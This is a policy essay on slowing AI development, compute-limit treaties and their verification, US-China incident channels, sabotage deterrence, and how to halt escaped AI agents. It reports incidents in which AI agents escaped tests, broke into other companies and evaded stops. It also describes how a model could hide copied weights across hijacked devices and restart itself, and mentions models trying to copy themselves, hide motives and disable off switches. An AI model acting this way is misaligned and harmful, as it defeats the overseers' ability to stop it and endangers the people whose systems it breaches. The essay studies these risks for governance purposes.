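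Much of the disagreement among those who want to slow down comes from different guesses about how long alignment will take. If it takes a year or two, Amodei's plan might be enough, provided it could gain that much time, but Gould and Bostock conclude that his current proposals would not. If it takes decades, only something like MIRI's proposal would help. Nobody has good evidence for either guess, so it would be sensible to build the means for a long halt before deciding whether to use them.

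### How far one country can slow down alone

A country that slows AI development alone can gain about as much time as its lead before its rival passes it. Suppose American developers are three months ahead of Chinese ones, roughly the gap in general ability between the best closed and open-weight models in early December. If the Americans drop to half speed and the Chinese do not, the two sides are level after six months, and the Americans have reached that level three months later than they would have at full speed. If the Americans drop to quarter speed, the two sides are level after four months, and the delay is again three months.

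In practice it might gain more, because American companies' internal models are further ahead and Chinese developers would probably slow down too if they had fewer new American models to distil.

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the American advantage over China should be measured by computing power for AI, of which the United States has about nine times as much, rather than by a lead of a few months. As AI does more of the research, computing power increasingly replaces researchers. The United States could then slow down and still speed up again if China came close.

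The 15 per cent cap gives a rough test of this argument. If the United States has 9 units of computing power, the cap leaves 1.35 for capabilities research. If China has 1 unit and spends 64 per cent of it on capabilities research, as the company in Larsen and Dean's example did, it uses 0.64. American developers together would still have about twice as much. But if five American companies shared the 1.35 units equally, each would have only 0.27, while China might pool its 0.64 in one project. Parrack lists this among the main objections, along with failing export controls and the risk that the United States could accidentally lose its lead.

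The American government could respond by letting companies share research, though this would make a theft more damaging. On these figures, the United States can accept a considerable slowdown for a year, but probably not for the many years that the AI Futures Project has in mind.

### What an agreement would limit

Treaties to limit AI development were proposed before the AI agents that now make them seem urgent existed. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) drafted a worldwide ban on dangerous AI development, drawing on the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. Scher and colleagues describe a similar agreement in more detail. In their proposal, a council led by the United States and China would run the agreement and try to bring in every other country.

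The main limit is on *training compute*, the total number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. The proposal has two thresholds:

- Below 10²² operations, anyone may train a model without permission.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer needs approval, and inspectors monitor the training.
- Above 10²⁴, nobody may train a model.

The upper limit is low enough to prevent anyone from training a new model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1 or gpt-oss-120B, two open-weight models from 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ operations to train. People could go on using the existing models. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and setting the limit too high could be disastrous.

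Governments would enforce the limits by counting chips, which are much easier to track than ideas and come from a handful of manufacturers. A site with 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips uses well over 100 megawatts, enough for a small city, so its power lines and cooling equipment make it hard to hide.

The agreement would require any group of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 would reach the lower threshold in about a week and the upper one in about two years. Someone with 16 unmonitored chips could therefore break the rule on approval fairly easily, but would struggle to train anything close to the upper limit.

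### How inspectors would look for cheating

Governments would first have to find the chips that already exist. They could compare manufacturers' sales records with owners' reports, then look for any missing chips using power consumption data, intelligence work, whistleblowers and inspections at short notice. Voluntary declarations would achieve little, because Washington and Beijing would each suspect the other of hiding chips. New chips would be easier to track because governments could start at the factory.

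Inspectors would then have to check what the chips were doing, because data centres use many of the same chips to train new models as to answer customers' questions. At first, inspectors would need continuous physical access. Later, tamper-resistant features in the chips might report whether the chips were training a model, so inspectors would need fewer visits. Visits could also expose commercial and military secrets, so each country would have to accept some spying by the other in order to check on it.

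Without inspections, an agreement depends on good faith. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, which had no inspection system, and then secretly expanded its programme to tens of thousands of workers. Western governments learned much of what they know about it from defectors.

The MIRI proposal would probably work well against a hidden data centre with 100,000 chips but poorly against one with a few hundred. A cheat could also spread its chips over many small sites and train a model over the internet. This is slow and technically difficult, but better training methods could make it easier.

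### Why a fixed computing limit weakens

Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that better algorithms reduce the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability by a factor of three each year. A developer that stays under a fixed limit can therefore train a better model every year. To prevent the strongest permitted model from improving, governments would have to divide the limit by three each year. The following table applies that rate to the limit of 10²⁴ operations.

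| Years after the agreement | What 10²⁴ operations would achieve, in first-year operations | Limit that would keep capability constant | Chips that could do the work of the original 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ | 16 |
| 1 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²³ | About 5 |
| 2 | 9 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²³ | About 2 |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²² | 1 |

If efficiency improved threefold each year, one chip could do the work of sixteen after about two and a half years. Inspectors would then have to look for single computers instead of data centres. If AI doubled the pace of research, efficiency would improve ninefold each year, and this would take only about 15 months. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven.

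Scher and colleagues would ban some research into AI algorithms. They estimated in 2025 that only thousands or tens of thousands of people had the skills to do this research, few enough for governments to interview and keep track of. They admit that governments could abuse such powers, but consider the race to superintelligence a greater danger to freedom.

AI agents have weakened this part of the plan. Inspectors can interview the researchers on their list, but an agent running on a permitted chip could test new training methods without involving any of them. Governments would also have to monitor what existing models do. The proposal was meant to avoid this by having governments act before AI could automate much AI research.

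Limits on training also miss improvements made after training. Caputo (2025) points out in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that developers were already getting better results by letting models reason for longer when they answer. A compute limit would still help hold back the next generation of models, but it would not remove the hacking ability of current models.

### What the United States and China have agreed

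The United States and China are much closer to setting up a direct line of communication than to signing a treaty. According to Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, they held official talks on AI in May 2024 and then none for more than two years. In May 2026, President Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing to start a new dialogue.

At their Washington summit in September, the United States and China "agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", according to the White House announcement quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). SI stands for "super intelligence", the term used for AI in the official fact sheet, The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The quoted sentence does not define an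 incident or set a deadline for reporting one. ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) adds that the two countries would also speed up work on military crisis communications.

Xi urged further safeguards at the summit and Trump resisted them, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In November Bessent said the dialogue should also let the two sides compare methods for testing advanced models before release. Such comparisons would be a modest start on verification, since inspectors need tests that both countries accept.

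Trump and Xi have not announced any limit on AI training or the speed of development. They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, Bessent said afterwards. But they did not settle their disputes over AI chips and export controls, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). They are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

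The channel could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If agents escaped from an American company and broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing might reasonably take the break-in for an attack by the US government. A quick warning would help, but the US government could give one only if it knew about the escape. OpenAI didn't work out that the intruders at Hugging Face were its own agents until a week after Hugging Face had cut them off. Both governments would therefore need domestic rules requiring companies to report escapes at once.

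An older commentary by China-US Focus doubts the value of an AI hotline because past crisis channels between the United States and China have worked badly. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, suggest regular meetings with a narrow agenda, drawing on the two countries' existing talks about military encounters at sea. Officials who already know each other are more likely to take a call, though their governments can still order them to refuse it.

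### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

If two states can't agree to slow down, each might try to stop the other from getting too far ahead. Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang describe this idea in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

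A state with sole control of superintelligence might be able to dominate every other state, and a state that lost control of it would endanger them all. Rivals therefore have a strong reason to sabotage any project that seems likely to succeed. If every state expects sabotage, they all gain little by racing and have a reason to hold back. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the great powers are already roughly in this position.

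The threatened actions would begin with spying on a rival's project and move on to secretly sabotaging its training runs. If that failed, a state could openly attack the project's computers or power supply and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. To keep such a conflict limited, the three authors recommend that states make clear how they would escalate and build data centres far from cities. They also favour inspections, which would let a state show that it was not seeking dominance.

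MAIM has the advantage of not requiring trust. In late 2026 the threat of theft and sabotage was also believable, since OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly only around SL3. Because MAIM depends on that weakness, it conflicts with stronger security. A developer that reached SL5 would be harder to steal from and harder to sabotage, so its rivals might feel they had to strike before it finished improving its security.

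A threat also needs a clear trigger. Everyone can tell when a nuclear weapon explodes, but AI could pass the critical point through a new training method or faster research by agents, without any change visible to a satellite. A state might attack an ordinary project if it acted on weak evidence, or act too late if it waited for strong evidence. Nuclear deterrence allows more time, because a state with missiles hidden in submarines can wait until after an attack and still retaliate.

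Sabotage may also achieve little. Stuxnet damaged about a thousand Iranian centrifuges, but Iran replaced them and went on enriching uranium. A developer can keep copies of its weights and code in many places, so a ruined training run might delay it by a few weeks. To stop a determined state for years, an attacker would probably have to destroy its chips and the factories that make them, which would be an act of war against a nuclear power.

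Escaped agents make this kind of deterrence even more dangerous. If Hugging Face had been a Chinese company and both governments had been expecting sabotage, Beijing would have had good reason in July to think the United States had started the sabotage.

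## Stopping a system that has already escaped

Inspections and slower development would make escapes rarer, but some will probably still happen. The harm then depends largely on how quickly people can stop the system. A developer with a good halt system can cut off an agent running on the developer's computers within a minute of deciding to. Nobody has a reliable way to stop copied weights running on other people's computers, and the most drastic methods could hurt more people than the escape.

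### The stages of a response

After an escape, responders have five jobs:

1. Notice it. This takes records that the agent can't alter, and a person or program that reads them.
2. Attribute it, which means working out which system is responsible and who runs it. Responders need to match a connection at the victim's end to a particular job at the developer's.
3. Halt it. Someone has to control the computers that the model runs on.
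4. Clean up. The agent may have left hidden programs, new accounts and stolen passwords behind.
5. Restore services, using backups older than the break-in.

A developer that sees its own agent misbehaving can halt it first and investigate later, but a victim usually can't. In July, Hugging Face could remove the agents that had broken into its servers, but it could not stop them because it didn't know whose they were.

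In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) warns that lifting emergency measures before removing the threat returns everyone to the original emergency.

### Where the model is running

An escaped agent needs a new response from its model for every step, so the developer can stop it everywhere by blocking its requests to the servers that run the model. This would have worked in the 2026 escapes because, as far as the companies have disclosed, the weights never left their servers.

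Switching off the model doesn't undo what the agent has already done. The malicious package that Claude Mythos 5 published, for example, would have stayed on the public registry until someone took it down. An agent that had stolen access to another company's model could also have that model continue the work, which only that company could then stop.

If someone or the agent itself has copied the weights, the developer's switch has no effect on the copy. Responders have to find the computers running it and get their owner to turn them off. A large model is easier to find because it needs many chips, and few people rent that many without leaving a record. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a 5-terabyte model needs about 63 of them just to hold its weights, or 16 if the file is compressed fourfold.

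Storing a copy of the model is much easier than running it. Five thousand home computers could hold a 5-terabyte copy by storing one gigabyte each, and criminals have controlled networks of hundreds of thousands of hijacked devices. Gruetzemacher describes an AI that hides its weights this way, along with a small program that monitors the news and restarts the model when governments relax their emergency measures. The restarted model would run very slowly, but that might be enough for it to gain access to better computers.

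Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* notes that people have already caught models trying to copy themselves, hide their motives and disable their off switches. These attempts fall far short of moving terabytes past a developer's defences, but they are a good reason to prepare for copied weights before anyone has had to deal with them.

### OpenAI's halt system

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks and can stop research jobs, including training, testing and data processing. Whenever a job sends a request to a model, the servers check that the job still has permission to run. A halt order withdraws that permission, so the servers reject the job's next request.

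This takes up to 35 seconds because permissions are stored temporarily, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026). OpenAI is trying to make it immediate. If Control Room fails or someone tampers with it, the servers refuse requests until it is working again. An agent therefore can't free itself by crashing Control Room and would have to forge a permission.

An agent that issues a command every five seconds can issue seven in 35 seconds. Seven hundred agents, roughly the number that joined the July attack, could issue 4,900. They could do some damage with that many commands, but the agents in the July attack took hours to get deep into Hugging Face.

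The system addresses the failure of OpenAI's automatic stop on 20 September. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that the alert fired about 12 minutes after the model's first successful message to an outside chatbot. If the monitor had immediately sent an order to a working Control Room, the run would have ended within 13 minutes of that message instead of continuing for another two and a half hours.

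A faster switch would have helped far less in July, when agents were on the internet for eleven days before the decisive alert. An agent stays free for as long as people take to notice the escape, decide what to do and halt the agent, and a faster switch shortens only the last step. OpenAI's monitors can now pause a job themselves when the risk looks high enough, which also shortens the decision, but they still have to detect the problem first.

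### Who can order a halt

A developer can always stop its own model, but it may be slow to do so if the model earns a lot of money or if staff think an alert is false. American law gives the government no clear power to force a developer to stop its model. The June export order cut off customers, which is different from stopping a model inside a company. Communications law lets the president close wire networks, but only after proclaiming war or the threat of war.

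On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face break-in, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill to fill this gap. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would cover AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, if the company offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. These companies would have to be able to stop a system from responding, cut off particular users, and shut the system down.

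The secretary of homeland security would give the order through the head of CISA, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. Any of four events would be enough:

- The system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- Its unintended conduct kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage.
- It conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
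- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for instance by changing its safety restrictions or getting access to its own weights without permission.

The company would have to obey at once, keep the weights and records for investigators, and warn its customers. It could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but asking would not suspend the order. It could also go to a federal appeals court. Ignoring the order could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

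The fourth event is very broad. It could arguably include a shopping assistant that buys the wrong shoes, but the bill requires a proportionate response, which may mean suspending one account.

A more important gap in the bill is that it doesn't count anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing" as an incident. This exempts companies from reporting such events within 15 days and removes the power to order a halt, because both depend on the definition of an incident. Some exemption makes sense, since testers deliberately provoke models into misbehaving and would do so less if every result led to an order to halt. But the July break-in began with a test, so OpenAI could have claimed the exemption, although the government could have replied that Hugging Face's servers were not part of any test. The bill might not cover unreleased models at all, because it applies to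 systems that a company offers to others.

The text on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI's disclosure, so its drafters may not have had such a case in mind. Congress could end the exemption as soon as a model reaches a computer whose owner has not agreed to the test, and could explicitly cover internal models.

A shutdown would also interrupt customers who rely on the model, as TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) points out. The bill directs the secretary to consider requiring developers to be able to move these customers to a backup or an earlier version of the model. This is one of the bill's better ideas, because an official will be less reluctant to shut down a model if hospitals that use it can switch to an earlier version.

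Senator John Kennedy proposed a bill that would leave the switch with the companies, but Senator Rand Paul blocked it in September, Stan reports. On 18 September California's governor, Gavin Newsom, told state officials to work towards a kill switch for frontier models and to test it periodically. Regular tests would probably have found the fault that kept OpenAI's automatic stop from working two days later, but none of these switches would stop a stolen copy of a model.

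### How drastic a response should be

Gruetzemacher's framework covers escapes where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. It ranks responses by how disruptive they are and distinguishes an AI resisting its operators from an accident, such as trading programs reacting to one another faster than anyone can follow.

| Class | Scale of disruption | Against an AI that resists | Against an accident |
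|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most one data centre | Closer monitoring, isolation, other AI systems | Automatic kill switches, sandboxes, human checks |
| 1 | Networks, computing clusters, robots | Network shutdowns, denial of computing power, international action | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, splitting up national networks |
| 2 | Power and production across wide areas | Shutting down power and factories despite catastrophic harm | Shutdowns across several countries, cutting links between them |

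Gruetzemacher recommends *circuit breakers* for accidents. These are automatic measures that trip early and reset easily, like those stock exchanges use to halt trading when prices fall too fast. If an AI resists, officials would escalate deliberately and keep each measure in place until they had verified that the threat was gone.

Responders may not know which kind of escape they face. In July, OpenAI's agents kept finding ways around obstacles, as an adversary would, but METR concluded that they were mainly looking for clues about a test's scorer. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that the framework gives no practical way to tell the two kinds apart. It also leaves out detection and barely covers how countries would coordinate.

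Automatic measures become dangerous as they grow. A national circuit breaker that checks for trouble every hour and gives a false alarm once in 100,000 checks would have about an 8 per cent chance of shutting the country down by mistake each year. Gruetzemacher accepts that circuit breakers generally don't suit Class 2, but suggests that a shutdown might have to go ahead by default if nobody can reach the people in charge. That seems reckless, because a storm can also cut communications.

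### RAND's last resorts

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, by RAND researcher Vermeer (2025), examines three actions the United States might take alone and at short notice against an AI that had spread around the world and threatened humanity.

A government could try to disable an escaped AI system by exploding nuclear weapons in space, which creates electromagnetic pulses that can damage electronics on the ground. Covering the contiguous United States with strong pulses would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. A building with metal siding and no windows weakens the pulse about tenfold, so data centres might survive while the power grid failed. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for an attack and retaliate.

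A government could try to shut down the internet so that copies of the AI could not spread or coordinate. The easiest target is probably the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run its central servers, nine of them with headquarters in the United States. But many other computers keep copies of the directory, so most lookups would keep working for about a day, and a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Cutting physical connections would mean disabling more than 1,000 exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables, and would still leave private links and satellites. After a shutdown, people would have to search for the AI without the internet.

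The last option is to release other AI programs that either use up the computing power the rogue AI needs or find and delete it. Nobody has built a program for this purpose, and it might get out of control itself. Gruetzemacher adds that a program sent to hunt a rogue AI would probably need as much freedom as its target.

Vermeer concludes that none of these is likely to be reliable. If people can locate the AI, cutting power to a particular data centre would do less harm.

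### Making a shutdown survivable

Gruetzemacher argues that societies should prepare to survive their own emergency measures. Such preparation could let officials act earlier, on weaker evidence. Suppose an escaped system might cause $500 billion in damage, and a shutdown costing $50 billion has an even chance of preventing it. The shutdown is worthwhile only if the chance of the damage is above 20 per cent, since 0.2 × 0.5 × 500 = 50. If backup power, food stocks and paper procedures cut the shutdown's cost to $10 billion, the threshold falls to 4 per cent.

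The framework also calls for measures that keep a shutdown possible. Power stations would have physical off switches that no software could override. Robots would stop unless they regularly received cryptographically signed permission from computers under human control. The switches look more reliable than the signatures, given the recent discoveries in cryptography.

Gruetzemacher presents these preparations as politically easier than slowing AI down. They would also help after a storm or an ordinary cyberattack, which is a good argument for them. But Gruetzemacher also says that no state has acted on existing research into feeding people after a global catastrophe, so the politics can't be that easy. The paper's suggestion that preparation might deter an AI from attempting a takeover is much more speculative, and Gruetzemacher concedes that a system expecting to be replaced might take the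 risk anyway.

### One escape, hour by hour

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises in which current and former American officials practised advising the president after a fictional cyberattack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. The players wanted to prepare for conflict if China was responsible, and to work closely with China if the culprit was a rogue AI. They could not do both, and at first they didn't know who or what was responsible. They also had no list of what to unplug, and they thought the government was poorly equipped to shut systems down. They agreed on some steps that made sense in either case, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised.

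An exercise like this shows what officials would want, but not whether it would work. Here is a smaller hypothetical escape, under the law as it stood in early December 2026. Agents being tested at an American AI company get onto the internet at midnight.

In the first hour, a monitor flags unusual outgoing traffic. This alert is the only evidence, and it may be false. The engineer on call has the authority to halt the test, which would waste perhaps $50,000 of computing and harm nobody outside the company. The engineer should halt it immediately, then save the records.

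By hour 3, the records show that the agents broke into a hosting company in Germany and that 1.25 terabytes, about the size of the compressed weights, went to a rented server. The chief executive has to decide whom to tell before anyone knows what the file was. California allows 15 days for a report, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but the hosting company needs to know now because only it can cancel the stolen access. CISA and the German government should get the same facts. Companies have been slower to disclose incidents. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that Australia learned only in September that an OpenAI agent had got round restrictions on a government health statistics site in June.

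In hour 5, the hosting company finds hidden programs on servers that hold the records of six hospitals. It can disconnect the servers on its own authority, and the evidence is strong because the company's records match the developer's. Without the servers, the hospitals would have to postpone operations and might turn ambulances away. The WannaCry attack of 2017 led to an estimated 19,000 cancelled appointments in England. But if the company waits, a hidden program could wipe the records or change a dose. The company could cut the servers' outside connections at once, then give the hospitals an hour to print their drug charts before shutting the servers down.

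**Hour 9.** The file turns out to be the model's weights, and a copy is running on 16 rented chips in Brazil. Neither the developer nor CISA can give orders there, so the US government has to ask the Brazilian government for help. It can support the request with payment records, network traffic and output that matches the stolen model's. The data centre's owner can switch off those machines with little harm to other customers, and should keep the drives so that investigators can see where else the copy sent data.

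At hour 12, an American electricity company finds one of the hidden programs in its office network. The company can disconnect its control systems from the internet and send staff to run substations by hand. This is expensive and makes a local outage somewhat more likely, but most customers keep their power.

An adviser in Washington suggests blacking out the whole region to cut power to any other copies of the AI. The energy secretary has emergency powers over the grid once the president declares a grid emergency, but Congress wrote them to keep electricity flowing. A blackout is also a bad idea because large data centres usually have generators with fuel for a day or more, so homes and water pumps would lose power long before the AI did. The blackout of August 2003 affected about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, and researchers attributed about 90 extra deaths in New York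 City to it. At the city's rate of extra deaths per resident, a similar outage across the whole United States would kill almost 4,000 people. Hospitals have generators too, but patients who depend on electrical equipment at home often don't.

At hour 16, investigators discover that the Brazilian copy attacked a Chinese telephone company before it went dark. The US government should use its new incident channel with Beijing straight away, even though its investigation is incomplete. It should say where the attack came from and give times and addresses that Chinese engineers can check against their own records. This would reveal something about an American company's model and security, but saying nothing would be riskier.

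**Day 3.** The hospitals have clean backups from before the escape and new passwords, and they want their systems back. German officials and the hosting company have to decide whether reconnecting them is safe. The drives from Brazil show no sign of a second copy, but nobody can prove that there isn't one. The hospitals can't keep working on paper until there is proof, so the hosting company reconnects them one at a time and watches for any sign that the hidden programs have returned.
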